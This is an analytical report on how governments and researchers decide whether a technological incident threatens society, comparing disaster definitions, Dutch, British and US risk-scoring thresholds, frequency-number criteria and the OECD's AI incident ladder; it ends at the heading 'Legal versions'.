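# How to Tell When a Technological Incident Threatens Society

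## What separates a local accident from a threat to society

Most technological failures, such as a burst boiler or a derailed train, affect only the area around them, and local emergency services deal with them. A few disrupt a whole country, or several at once. Governments and risk bodies try to tell the two apart early because this determines who takes command and how much money and equipment to send. Researchers in disasters and crisis management have worked on the problem for decades, and writers on AI policy have recently taken it up.

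The number of deaths, the most obvious measure of an incident, can be a misleading guide to whether it threatens society. On 26 May 2026 a tank of caustic liquid collapsed at a pulp and paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 workers, according to OPB's *Longview paper mill slapped with $10M in state fines* (2026). About 40 firefighters and paramedics responded, along with a regional hazardous-materials team, and the authorities saw no immediate threat to the public, according to Japan Today's *Deaths reported after tank implodes at Washington state pulp and paper mill*. In July 2024 a faulty software update stopped work in hospitals, airports and banks in many countries but caused no known deaths. The update disrupted more of society than the tank collapse did, even though the collapse killed more people.

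### Incident, emergency, disaster, crisis

People use these four words loosely, often for the same event, and the official definitions disagree at the edges.

*Incident* is the broadest term. It means an event in which a technology causes harm, and some definitions also include events that could have caused harm but did not. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that regulators and databases differ on whether to include these events, according to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), a study of the rules for passing AI incidents up to higher authorities. A near miss is an event that caused little or no harm but could easily have caused a lot.

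The term *emergency* adds urgency. *UK Central Government Arrangements for Responding to an Emergency* (2010) explains that in British law the word covers any situation that seriously damages, or threatens to seriously damage, people's welfare, the environment or national security. A dam that may burst tonight is therefore already an emergency.

A disaster is a serious disruption of how a community or society functions, with losses that may strain its ability to cope. UNDRR's *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction*, a United Nations glossary, notes that some people use "disaster" and "emergency" interchangeably, although an emergency can occur without seriously disrupting a community or society.

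Whether an event is a crisis depends partly on perception. *Transboundary Crises Through the Eyes of Policymakers* (2014) reports growing agreement among researchers that a crisis occurs when policymakers see a serious threat to the basic values of their institution, feel pressed for time and did not expect the situation. An event can meet this definition without causing any deaths, and two governments can disagree about whether the same event is a crisis and both be right. The British Government Communication Service's *Emergency planning framework primer* gives a rougher rule of thumb that every crisis is an emergency, but some emergencies are not crises.

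None of these words settles how big an event is, because "big" can mean at least four things: the number of victims, the geographic reach, the number of sectors that stop working (health care, transport, finance and so on), or the damage to institutions when people stop trusting a government or a bank to do its job. Events often score high on some of these measures and low on others. Longview scores high on victims and fairly low on the rest. The 2010 eruption of the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull is close to the reverse. It paralysed air traffic and left tens of thousands of travellers stuck in airports (Boin, 2018, *The Transboundary Crisis*). Its geographic reach was enormous, but the damage fell mainly on one sector.

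*From Corona Virus to Corona Crisis* argues that people judge a crisis to be more severe the more it crosses the boundaries between parts of society. This claim is about perception, and people can greatly overestimate or underestimate the harm. An assessor does better to record the four measures separately than to rely on one overall impression of size.

### What people use a definition for

Officials and lawmakers use definitions of threatening events to raise an alarm and decide who takes charge, to choose what to plan for, and to impose legal duties before anything has gone wrong.

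A definition used to raise the alarm has to work in the first hours, when information is poor, and it has to lead to somebody taking command. The UK government's *The Amber Book* (2025) is the doctrine that British ministries follow when they handle a crisis together. Civil Service World's *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office* quotes its rule for the gravest cases, which is that the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, takes the lead when a crisis has "whole-of-system implications". The quoted rule sets no threshold in deaths or money, so someone has to judge whether a crisis qualifies. The Government Communication Service's *Crisis communications operating model* gives government press officers a graded version of the same idea, with three activation levels based on the incident's severity and breadth. The size of the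 team, the budget and the final say over public messages change with the nature of the crisis.

The definition used to raise an alarm can be loose, because a false alarm usually does far less harm than a missed one. The online glossary CIPedia lists two European definitions in its entry *Disaster*. The EU's Civil Protection Mechanism, through which the Union helps member states in trouble, counts any situation that has, or may have, a severe impact on people, the environment or property. The Council of Europe counts only natural events, and only when local resources cannot relieve the damage unaided. Under the EU definition, a duty officer could act while a tank at a paper mill was still leaking. The Council of Europe's definition would exclude that leak because it is not a natural event, and even in a natural disaster the officer would have to wait to see whether local crews failed.

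Planners work years ahead and cannot prepare for everything, so they need a definition that limits the list of threats. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those that assessors expect to occur less than once in 100,000 years. Setting a minimum likelihood keeps the work manageable, but someone must then estimate the likelihood of events that have never happened, and experts' timelines for advanced AI differ by orders of magnitude.

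Even a sensible entry on the list can mislead planners. Pandemic influenza topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread, as they did with COVID-19. Choosing scenarios by hand also introduces bias. Of the 15 scenarios that the United States once used for national planning, 12 concerned terrorism. China has chosen more broadly. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that the country's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases for monitoring and prevention.

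Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments collect a varied set of scenarios without considering how likely each one is. For each scenario, planners would ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible for it, and what legal powers the response would need. The pilot rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, so its rankings are at best illustrative, but planners can already answer these questions without a forecast.

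Legal duties need wording that a company can apply to itself before an accident. Workplace safety law bound the Longview mill long before its tank failed, and the state's labor department has since cited the company for 75 violations. A federal inquiry found that contractors had warned the mill at least three times in ten months that the tank's walls had thinned dangerously, OPB reports. A rule that applied only after deaths would have had no force until the tank collapsed on the morning of 26 May.

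Officials run into trouble when they use a definition made for one of these jobs to do another. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, uses thresholds of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer can see from these figures what scale of harm it must try to prevent, but they are reached too late to serve as an alarm. Gomez and colleagues give the example of someone stealing a model's weights, the trained numbers that let whoever holds them run the model. The developer can detect the theft but can't see what the thief does next, and on their reading the California law requires death, injury or property damage before the theft counts as a critical safety incident.

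Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a country must report even a single case of smallpox. A list of named diseases works well as an alarm but would work poorly for planning, because it leaves out diseases nobody has encountered yet. A duty officer can work with loose wording such as "may have a severe impact", but a company's lawyers could argue for months over whether it covers their product. Gomez and colleagues similarly criticize the phrase "serious harm to a person's health" in the EU AI Act because it gives developers no measurable level at which harm becomes serious.

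Statisticians also use definitions to count disasters, and the same tension appears within a single database. *General Definitions and Concepts*, the guide to the international disaster database EM-DAT, formally defines a disaster as an event that overwhelms local capacity and makes a request for national or international help necessary. EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria* are much simpler. An event is included if it kills at least ten people, affects at least 100, or leads to a call for international assistance or a declaration of emergency. The Longview collapse qualifies on deaths alone, but whether it overwhelmed capacity depends on whether one considers the town's or the state's.

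### Town, state, union, world

A test for whether an incident threatens society has to specify the society, which may be a town, a state, a union of states such as the EU, or the world. The same event can overwhelm a smaller society while barely affecting the larger one that contains it.

Longview needed help from the state. *Washington National Guard responds to Longview paper mill incident* (2026), from the US military's news service DVIDS, reports that the governor sent a 22-member specialist team and 28 people from a second unit to assist with air monitoring, decontamination and recovery. Eight airmen followed to search for the dead. The state's emergency managers stood ready for further requests, which might have included help with an evacuation, according to Spokane Public Radio's *Chemical tank implosion in southwest WA leaves at least 1 dead* (2026). Because these were Washington's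 own forces acting under its orders, the response was local only if "local" means the state rather than the town.

UNDRR defines a small-scale disaster as one that affects only local communities but requires assistance from beyond them, and a large-scale disaster as one that affects a society and requires national or international assistance. Longview looks like a small-scale disaster by these definitions. But where the assistance comes from depends partly on political borders. Washington has more inhabitants than Denmark, and if the same tank had collapsed in Denmark, the national government might well have sent the specialist teams. The event would then have met part of the definition of a large-scale disaster, even though the harm was the same.

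The size of the unit also determines how much loss it can absorb. *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, an essay by the sociologist E. L. Quarantelli for the Social Science Research Council, compares two events that most people would call disasters. The 1985 earthquake in Mexico City destroyed less than two percent of the city's housing, and people who lost their homes moved in with friends and relatives elsewhere in the metropolitan area. Hurricane Hugo destroyed or badly damaged more than 90 percent of the homes on St. Croix, so hardly anyone there had a spare room to offer. An assessor who takes St. Croix as the unit would conclude that the community had stopped working, while one who takes the whole United States would conclude that it had suffered a bad hurricane.

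Some severity scales start so high that they exclude most accidents. Mengesha and colleagues use three levels, the lowest of which is "systemic/national", followed by global catastrophe and human extinction or its equivalent. This scale would be useless to a county fire chief, but it is reasonable for their purpose, which is to plan for extreme events.

### Crises that cross borders and policy sectors

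Some events do not fit the pattern described so far, in which an event strikes one unit and the unit above it sends help. Political scientists call a threat a transboundary crisis when it crosses both national borders and the borders between policy sectors, such as health and transport. SARS, a viral disease, spread from China through Hong Kong to 37 countries and caused a health crisis in Toronto. Failures can spread in a similar way between systems that depend on one another. The OECD's *Resilience Strategies and Approaches to Contain Systemic Threats* points out that a hospital, for instance, needs the power grid, information systems and medical supply chains to run smoothly.

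According to Boin, such crises have five features. They have no single site or sector to organise a response around. They build up slowly, often out of sight, and then escalate fast. Their causes are very hard to trace while the crisis is unfolding. Many organisations share responsibility, and there is no ready-made solution.

A crisis that crosses national or sector boundaries is hard to command. One country may treat the event as a local matter while another hands it to the head of government, and a shortage in one sector may be a public safety problem in another. Coordination works when the participants know who the key players are and what authority each one has, but they often do not know this in such a crisis. Centralisation requires somebody with power over all of them, and national governments seldom give that power to an international body, least of all during a crisis.

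In *Managing Transboundary Crises*, Boin, Rhinard and Ekengren judge that the EU has a modest but promising capacity to help a member state overwhelmed by a disaster, but not enough to handle epidemics, financial crises and other threats that cross borders and policy fields within the Union. Part of the reason is that a country can lend pumps to a flooded neighbour, but has much less to lend when the same failure has struck at home. Quarantelli's SSRC essay describes a similar problem after Hurricane Katrina. The small cities of southern Mississippi would normally have looked for help to New Orleans, the nearest big city, but New Orleans was itself under water.

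A weakness of this idea is that almost every crisis qualifies. *D7.2 Summary of key research findings and policy recommendations*, from the London School of Economics, observes that very few crises lack transboundary traits once legal, organisational and professional boundaries count as well as national ones. A plant fire in Canada, which Quarantelli also describes, drew 348 organisations, including 27 federal bodies, 25 provincial ones, 31 fire departments and at least 52 participants from the private sector. The response crossed nearly all of these boundaries, although the fire affected only one community. Harm that spreads to another country or sector is therefore the sign to look for when judging a threat to society.

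### The order of the questions

An assessor who has chosen a unit can then ask, in this order:

1. How much harm has the event done, in deaths, injuries and money?
2. Can the unit cope with its own people, money and equipment?
3. Is the failure spreading to other places or other systems?
4. Are people losing trust in the institutions they rely on?
5. What is the right decision if the facts are still incomplete?

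Harm comes first because it is usually the easiest to count. Capacity comes second because a count means little until it is compared with the means to respond. A low answer on either should not end the inquiry. The July 2024 outage, for example, would have been ruled out if judged only by deaths, but its spread would have qualified it. Trust often changes later, since people judge a government partly by how it handled the event.

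Incomplete facts are last on the list, but they affect every answer above them. In 2004 the US government opened an operations centre with a huge budget and hundreds of specialists to assemble an accurate picture of any crisis. Boin writes that when Katrina broke the levees the following year, the federal authorities took more than 24 hours to understand that New Orleans was under water.

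## Setting thresholds on deaths, injuries and money

Several governments have published the number of deaths, or the sum of money, at which they start to treat an event as a national matter, and their figures differ widely. An accident that killed 1,500 people would get the highest score in Britain's national risk register but only the second highest in the Dutch equivalent, although the Netherlands has about a quarter of Britain's population. The figures differ partly because officials chose them for different purposes.

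### The Dutch test for critical infrastructure

In 2015 the Dutch government drew up a list of the country's most critical services. Officials estimated the damage that a breakdown in each process, such as power transmission or drinking water supply, would cause, and sorted the processes into two categories by the size of that damage. The thresholds for these categories appear in the Dutch Ministry of Security and Justice's *Letter of 9 April 2015 from the Minister of Security and Justice* (2015) to the House of Representatives.

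| Kind of harm | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | More than about €50 billion in damage, or a fall of about 5% in real income | More than about €5 billion in damage, or a fall of about 1% in real income |
| Physical | More than 10,000 people dead, seriously injured or chronically ill | More than 1,000 people dead, seriously injured or chronically ill |
| Social | More than 1 million people with emotional problems or serious problems with basic survival | More than 100,000 such people |
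| Domino effect | At least two other sectors break down | No criterion |

Meeting one criterion is enough for either category. (The ministry wrote "at least one of four" for both, though it listed only three for category B.) A payment system failure could qualify on economic damage alone, even if it injured nobody, and the ministry put retail payments in category B. It put national power transmission, drinking water and the handling of nuclear material in category A. The categories also help the authorities set priorities when incidents occur.

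The physical criterion counts the dead, the seriously injured and the chronically ill together. A chemical leak that left 1,001 people with lasting lung disease would exceed the category B limit, and so would an explosion that killed 1,001. This hardly matters when deciding whether to protect a chemical plant, since either outcome is bad enough to justify protection, but it matters a lot to someone who borrows the limits to compare two past events.

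The figures are also more than a decade old. In 2022 the EU adopted a directive on the resilience of critical entities, which gives all member states the same criteria for judging whether a disruption would be significant. These include how many people use the service, how far other sectors depend on it and how large an area an incident could affect. The directive sets no common figures, and each state may add its own thresholds. The 2015 limits are still a useful model of a test with several criteria, but they may no longer be Dutch policy.

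### Scoring scenarios on a five-step scale

A single threshold sorts events into only two groups. Planners who must compare a flood with a cyberattack want more levels, and the Dutch and the British both use five.

The Dutch method goes back to 2007. Van der Horst, Pruyt, Wijnmalen and colleagues (2012), in *Working with scenarios, risk assessment and capabilities*, say its purpose is to measure different kinds of disaster in the same terms, so that the government can compare them and decide which capabilities to strengthen. For the *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022*, ANV, a network of analysts built around five research organisations and two intelligence services, wrote short storylines for more than 60 threats. Experts then rated the consequences of each scenario on 18 criteria, from A ("limited") to E ("catastrophic"). ANV groups these criteria under six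 national interests: territory, physical safety, the economy, ecology, social and political stability, and the international legal order. The experts also estimated the chance that each scenario would occur within five years, from below 0.05 percent to above 50 percent, and ANV plotted likelihood against impact. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, lists the same interests and criteria on its current page about the method.

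Deaths and costs are measured in natural units, and each class is ten times as large as the one below it. For criteria without such units, experts make a judgment. They rate damage to the democratic system, for example, by how many of its five elements are harmed, how badly and for how long. These elements include the independence of the courts and the functioning of political representation.

ANV holds that society is disrupted once the consequences for a single interest reach class C, "serious", which starts at 100 deaths or €500 million in costs. An airliner crash that killed 150 people would therefore count as societal disruption even if every hospital, bank and railway in the country worked normally the next morning. The limits for critical infrastructure in the 2015 letter are much higher, at €5 billion and €50 billion, the amounts at which classes D and E begin. So the Dutch state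 has used one threshold for saying that an event disrupts society and another, ten times as high, for deciding which infrastructure deserves special protection.

The UK government scores risks in a similar way in its *National Risk Register*, whose latest edition came out on 14 July 2026. The register covers acute risks, meaning sudden events that call for an emergency response, and leaves slow-moving ones to a separate process. For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of the risk, excluding very unlikely variants. They score this scenario on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international relations and the environment.

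The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) gives example indicators for deaths, casualties and cost, unchanged from the *National Risk Register 2023* (2023). The 2026 edition seems to have kept them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a "moderate" score as up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds, the same as a year earlier.

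The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which deals with epidemics and environmental hazards, published its first *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* in June 2026. The HSRA uses the register's scenarios where the two overlap, but some of its scoring thresholds differ because it focuses on health.

| Score | Dutch deaths (ANV) | Dutch costs (ANV) | British deaths (2025 register) | British costs (2025 register) | British deaths (UKHSA) |
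|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or A | Fewer than 10 | Under €50 million | 1–8 | Millions of pounds | 0–40 |
| 2 or B | 10–100 | Under €500 million | 9–40 | Tens of millions | 41–200 |
| 3 or C | 100–1,000 | Under €5 billion | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions | 201–1,000 |
| 4 or D | 1,000–10,000 | Under €50 billion | 201–1,000 | Billions | 1,001–5,000 |
| 5 or E | More than 10,000 | Over €50 billion | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions | 5,001 or more |

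On deaths alone, the paper mill collapse in Longview, which killed 11 people, would rate B on the Dutch scale, 2 in the British register and 1 on UKHSA's scale, none of which counts as serious.

In the top category of each scale, a British catastrophe begins at about one death per 68,000 inhabitants and a Dutch one (class E) at about one per 1,800, so the Dutch threshold is nearly 40 times higher per head. One likely reason is that the gravest scenarios in the Dutch assessment are a flood from the sea and a new pandemic, and a class E that began at 1,000 deaths could not separate them from much smaller disasters. Neither threshold marks a natural point where a society starts to fail.

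### Turning seven scores into one

Once an event has seven scores, they have to be combined, and the rule for combining them can matter more than the scores. The UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 3* (2015) scored five dimensions from 0 to 5 and took the mean. The 2023 and 2025 editions state that officials "combined" the seven scores, without giving a formula. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes impact as "driven by the most severe consequences" across the dimensions. It gives no formula either, but the simplest reading is that the highest score sets the overall impact, whereas UKHSA still averages the scores.

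Suppose an event scores 5 on essential services and 1 on each of the other six dimensions. Its mean score is (5 + 6 × 1) / 7, or about 1.6, which lies between "minor" and "limited", but its maximum is 5, "catastrophic". A second event that scores 3 on every dimension has a mean and a maximum of 3. An official who ranks events by their mean will put the second event well above the first, and one who ranks them by their maximum will reverse the order.

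The shape of the scale provides a mathematical argument for using the maximum. The British bands for deaths grow roughly fivefold at each step, so a score of s stands for a harm of about 5^(s−1) units: 1 unit for a score of 1, 25 for a score of 3 and 625 for a score of 5. If harms on all seven dimensions grew at that rate and could be added together, the narrow event would total 625 + 6 = 631 units, or 5.01 on the scale, so the six minor harms barely change the score. The broad event would total 7 × 25 = 175 units, or about 4.2. On these assumptions, the maximum is almost exactly right for the narrow event and about one step too low for the broad one, while the mean is more than three steps too low for the narrow event.

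Those assumptions are generous. The British cost bands grow tenfold, and nobody has shown that a unit of environmental damage equals a unit of lost schooling. Still, averaging scores on a logarithmic scale dilutes an extreme harm, and a test for threats to society is meant to catch extreme harms. Using the maximum hides how widespread the harm is, because an event that scores 5 on one dimension gets the same result as one that scores 5 on all seven. An assessor can avoid both problems by reporting all seven scores alongside whatever single figure the form requires.

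The register's impact score for water infrastructure failure rose from 1 in the 2025 edition to 5 in 2026, although the actual danger did not grow hundreds of times in a year. The UK government attributes the increase to further analysis, which found much larger effects on essential services than officials had expected. A rule that gives the worst dimension the most influence over the total would also push the score up.

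### A separate cut-off for each hazard

The United States used a different approach in its Strategic National Risk Assessment, which the Department of Homeland Security first produced in 2011. The analysts wanted to compare only events with a strategic, national-level impact. According to a working draft of the *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), they left out the small cyberattacks that occur daily and kept those that could produce national awareness.

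The department's public summary of December 2011 set a threshold for each hazard. A flood, earthquake, hurricane or wildfire counted as a national-level event if it caused more than $100 million in direct economic losses. A dam failure counted if it killed at least one person. Contaminated food had to put at least 100 people in hospital and require a response from several states. A cyberattack on data had to cost at least $1 billion, but one with physical effects qualified if it caused a single death or $100 million in losses. A chemical release had to kill at least one person outside the site, or kill at least one person anywhere and lead to an off-site evacuation or order to shelter. Longview would probably not have qualified, since the dead were workers at the mill and the authorities saw no immediate threat to the public.

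Tailoring the cut-off to each hazard has advantages. Floods are common and expensive, so a money threshold filters them well, while dam failures are rare enough in the United States that analysts can study every fatal one. The department also used money for some hazards and casualties for others without treating the two as equivalent, so it did not have to say how many dollars equal a death.

But the list can't be used to tell whether an incident threatens society. A dam failure that drowns one person is a local tragedy, and a data attack that costs $900 million may stop work across several industries, yet only the dam failure would qualify. The cut-offs make sense for choosing which events to include in a study that then estimated how bad each kind could get.

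Even $1 billion is a low threshold in an economy as large as the American one. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites official counts of 14 US disasters costing more than $1 billion each in 2018 and 27 in 2024. By that threshold, a disaster would have threatened American society about every two weeks in 2024. The Dutch figure of €5 billion is much larger relative to the country's economy, which is far smaller than the American one. Money thresholds therefore need to be set relative to a measure such as national income. The Dutch letter of 2015 is unusual in giving such a measure beside its euro figures.

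Thresholds also differ in which costs they count. The American thresholds for natural hazards use direct losses, while the British register of 2015 used the effect on the overall economy and explicitly excluded the cost of repairs. A flood that wrecks 2,000 houses in a town with little industry would therefore look worse under the American definition, and a week without card payments would look worse under the British one.

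### How often may an accident kill fifty people?

The cut-offs described so far depend only on how much harm an event does. Regulators of hazardous industry also consider how often such an event is likely to happen. Because disasters can never be completely ruled out, the Dutch government committed itself to managing risk instead of promising absolute safety (Jongejan, 2008, *How safe is safe enough*). For accidents that could kill many people at once, regulators use a frequency-number criterion, which sets the highest tolerable yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill N or more people.

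Britain's criterion combines one death toll with one frequency. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people be considered intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 per year. A plant exactly at the limit would have about a 0.8 percent chance of such an accident over 40 years of operation. Even below the limit, British law requires the operator to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

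The Dutch guide value is a line. Under the rules for hazardous sites that applied before a new planning law took effect in January 2024, accidents killing 10 or more people should occur no more often than once in 100,000 years at a given site. For 100 or more deaths the figure was once in 10 million years, and for 1,000 or more it was once in a billion. All three points satisfy the formula

F(N) = 10⁻³ / N² per year.

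The formula squares the number of deaths, so when the death toll rises tenfold, the permitted frequency falls a hundredfold. This reflects a strong aversion to large accidents. Local authorities could allow a site to exceed the guide value, but they had to justify the decision.

Suppose, for example, that a plant's engineers identify three possible accidents: one that would kill 12 people, with a frequency of 4 per million years; one that would kill 60, with a frequency of 1 per million years; and one that would kill 200, with a frequency of 1 per 100 million years. To find F for a given N, they add the frequencies of all accidents that would kill at least N people.

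| Deaths | Plant's frequency per million years | Dutch guide value per million years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or more | 4 + 1 + 0.01 = 5.01 | 6.9 | Within |
| 60 or more | 1 + 0.01 = 1.01 | 0.28 | Exceeds |
| 200 or more | 0.01 | 0.025 | Within |

The plant exceeds the Dutch limit for every N from 32 to 60 because of the middle accident. It easily meets the British criterion, since its frequency for 50 or more deaths is 1.01 per million years and the limit is 200 per million years.

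At 50 deaths the two countries' figures differ by a factor of 500, but the British figure is the highest risk the regulator will accept, while the Dutch one was a target from which an authority could depart. Both apply to one site at a time, so they don't limit the combined risk from many sites. A country with 1,000 sites exactly at the British limit should expect an accident that kills 50 or more people every five years.

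A frequency criterion is of little direct help once a tank has burst, but it should affect how officials interpret the event. If a company's analysis estimated that an accident would happen once in a million years and it happens in year six, the analysis was most likely wrong, and it may also have been used to justify other plants that are still running. Engineers also need a record of past failures to estimate frequencies. California's SB 53 has a casualty figure close to the British one but no frequency.

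### Objections to numerical thresholds

The fullest published critique is Vlek's (2013) *How Solid Is the Dutch (and the British) National Risk Assessment*, which uses decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, to examine the Dutch method step by step. It concludes that the method's weaknesses are not unique to the Netherlands. Three of its criticisms apply directly to thresholds: the rules for evaluating impact are rigid, they force comparisons between very different scenarios, and it is unclear how the results should lead to a decision to accept or reduce a risk. Vlek also warns that expert-driven assessments may pre-empt judgments that belong to politicians.

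Rigid bands suggest more precision than the evidence supports. In the British register, 200 deaths score a 3 and 201 score a 4, but no one knows the exact toll in the early days of a disaster. The published casualty bands also overlap, so 17 or 18 casualties fit both the first and second bands, and exactly 400 fit both the third and fourth. Estimates are even less certain for events that have never happened. *Assessing and Addressing US Health Security Risks*, which argues for a US national risk assessment, concedes that conclusions about rare events can be highly uncertain and should not be the sole basis of any decision.

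Wide bands partly protect scores from errors in the estimates. When each band covers a fivefold or tenfold range, doubling an estimate moves it by at most one step. Officials also publish their uncertainty. UKHSA gives each score a confidence rating, and a low rating extends the range by up to two steps, so a 3 held with low confidence may stand for anything from 1 to 5. Publishing such a wide range is honest, but it gives a planner hardly any information about that risk.

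Comparing unlike harms is harder to defend. When two harms get the same score and count equally in the total, the scheme implies an exchange rate between them. At the boundaries between the Dutch bands, that rate is always €5 million per death, with 10 deaths corresponding to €50 million, 100 to €500 million and 1,000 to €5 billion. In the British register, the rate rises from about £1 million per death at the bottom of the scale to about £10 million at the threshold for a 5, because the money bands grow faster than the death bands. UKHSA's cut-offs imply about £2 million per death at the top of the scale, and probably nobody in government decided on this fivefold difference between the two British documents.

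In its national risk analysis, the Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection uses marginal costs, which put a price on each additional unit of harm so that analysts can add different kinds of harm together. People may find these prices offensive, but they can see and dispute them. Other bodies have moved away from a single number. The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Risk is more than just a number* (1996) devoted a chapter to dissimilar risks and an annex to examples of risk profiles, which describe a risk by several attributes at once. Under the *Handleiding Regionale risico inventarisatie en analyse* (2026), a manual from the Dutch institute for public safety (NIPV), regional planners interpret the impact on vital interests qualitatively and analyse the resilience of society and of the emergency response in a separate step.

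Thresholds on casualties also miss events like the software outage of July 2024, which would get the lowest score for deaths in any of these schemes. A scheme is much less likely to miss such events if a high score for lost services or economic damage is enough to qualify an event by itself. The 2026 British register has a new entry for digital resilience failure, which draws on lessons from that outage, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that officials rate the impact of a digital outage at anywhere from moderate to catastrophic. British and Dutch assessors also try to score the public's reaction, but they agree less on how to measure it.

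ANV lets ministers choose whether to prepare for the most likely threats or the most serious ones, which addresses part of Vlek's worry. But the decision that disruption starts at class C is also a political judgment, and it appears in a methodological annex. Vlek recommended that outsiders review the main parts of these assessments. Britain later did this when the Cabinet Office asked engineers to examine its method in 2021. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* sets out the lessons. The academy wanted decisions to depend more on impact and preparedness and less on likelihood. It also wanted planners to consider a range of scenarios for each risk, because a single worst case can hide how differently the same hazard might unfold.

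The best defence of numerical thresholds is that other people can check them. Two officials with the same casualty count and table will reach the same score, and a minister who wants to make a crisis look smaller has to dispute the count or change the table, both of which leave a trace. The UK government also argues that standard scales let businesses and emergency planners compare threats accurately. "Accurately" is too strong, given the water score, but critics can show that the Dutch and British cut-offs for a catastrophe are nearly 40 times apart per head only because both governments published them. They couldn't make that comparison if the cut-offs were phrases such as "whole-of-system implications", which can't be measured.

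Fixed thresholds also don't reflect how much help is available. ANV states that it assumes present levels of resilience rather than evaluating them. Under the British bands, an incident that leaves 100 people with serious burns scores 3 for casualties whether nearby hospitals have 200 suitable beds or five.

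## Testing whether the response is overwhelmed

The capacity test fills that gap by comparing the harm with the means to respond. An event threatens a town, region or country when it strains or exceeds what the place can handle with its own people, money and equipment. By this test, those 100 burns cases would be a disaster where there are only five beds, but difficult and still manageable where there are 200.

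Disaster researchers and lawmakers have both adopted the idea but word it differently. Some definitions require that the unit has failed to cope, while others require only that the event might strain it. Two officials using different definitions can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same event.

### How the UN moved capacity out of its definition

In its 2009 glossary, the UN's disaster-risk office, then called UNISDR, defined a disaster as a serious disruption with widespread losses that exceeds a community's or society's ability "to cope using its own resources". UNISDR stated that the comments after each definition were not part of it, but exceeded capacity was in the definition itself. A flood that ruined a valley was therefore not a disaster if local crews dealt with it unaided.

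UNISDR had dropped that condition by August 2015, when it circulated a draft revision. Specialists had searched about 35,000 documents and 220 glossaries to see how people used the terms, and more than 40 experts had met in Italy to discuss the wording. UNISDR's *Proposed Updated Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction* (2015) still required losses to be widespread but moved capacity to the comments, which said that a disaster "may test or exceed" it. The final definition, in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2016), also dropped "widespread". It allows a disaster to occur "at any scale" and requires only one type of loss. The Assembly adopted the report in February 2017.

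Exceeded capacity is therefore now a possible effect of a disaster rather than a requirement for one. The current definition still includes capacity, but as a factor that helps explain the losses. Disasters result when a hazardous event interacts with "conditions of exposure, vulnerability and capacity", so a village with boats may lose fewer people to a flood than a village without them. The flood does not have to exceed the village's capacity to count as a disaster.

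One likely reason for the change is that the same working group was choosing indicators for the Sendai Framework, a UN agreement to reduce disaster losses by 2030. The indicators cover small and frequent disasters as well as large and rare ones. Under the 2009 wording, countries would have had to leave out every flood that local crews managed alone. A country that doubled its fire service would also have recorded fewer disaster deaths, partly because fewer of its floods would have counted as disasters.

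UNDRR still applies the old condition in its definitions of small-scale and large-scale disasters, since both require outside help. Oddly, a community that copes alone can therefore suffer a disaster that is neither small-scale nor large-scale. The current wording suits statisticians, who want to count every disaster, but the 2009 version is more useful to an official deciding whether to send help.

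### The OECD's ladder for AI

The OECD borrowed the newer UN wording for AI. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew on more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws and proposed three levels of actual harm. (Events that could plausibly lead to harm are "hazards", which the OECD classifies separately.)

An *AI incident* is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or of certain legal protections, or damage to property, communities or the environment.

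A *serious AI incident* involves a death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious breach of rights, or serious damage. The OECD matched this level to the "serious incident" in the EU AI Act, and it lets each jurisdiction decide what counts as serious.

The OECD defines an *AI disaster* as a serious AI incident that also disrupts the functioning of a community or society and "may test or exceed its capacity to cope, using its own resources". Perset and Aranda took this from the definitions of UNDRR and the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies, and most of the words match the UN text. But the OECD moved "may test or exceed" from the UN's annotation into the definition itself, so its version looks like a return to the 2009 condition, although it is far weaker.

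The words "may" and "test" make the clause weak. "May" makes a possibility sufficient, and "test" covers strain that the community withstands, such as the demand on most city ambulance services on New Year's Eve. Almost any event that disrupts a community could test its ability to cope, so the clause excludes little. In practice, an assessor has to rely on the other half of the definition, the disruption of a community or society, for which the OECD gives no measure.

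The OECD also allows the effects of a disaster to be "immediate and localised". Suppose an AI dispatch system sends ambulances to the wrong addresses in a town of 5,000 people for one night, and a patient dies. The death makes this a serious incident, and the failure disrupts a community and certainly tests the town's capacity. It probably meets the OECD's definition of an AI disaster, but no national government would treat it as a threat to society.

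The ladder can also miss much larger events. Suppose an AI system that manages card payments fails across a whole country, and engineers restore it after three days. Nobody dies, and because the disruption is reversible, the event does not meet the infrastructure criterion for a serious incident. It might not count as an AI disaster either, since every AI disaster must be a serious incident. An assessor could still classify it as a serious incident under the property criterion, because the OECD treats financial losses as damage to property, but that is a roundabout way to classify an infrastructure failure.

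### Legal versions

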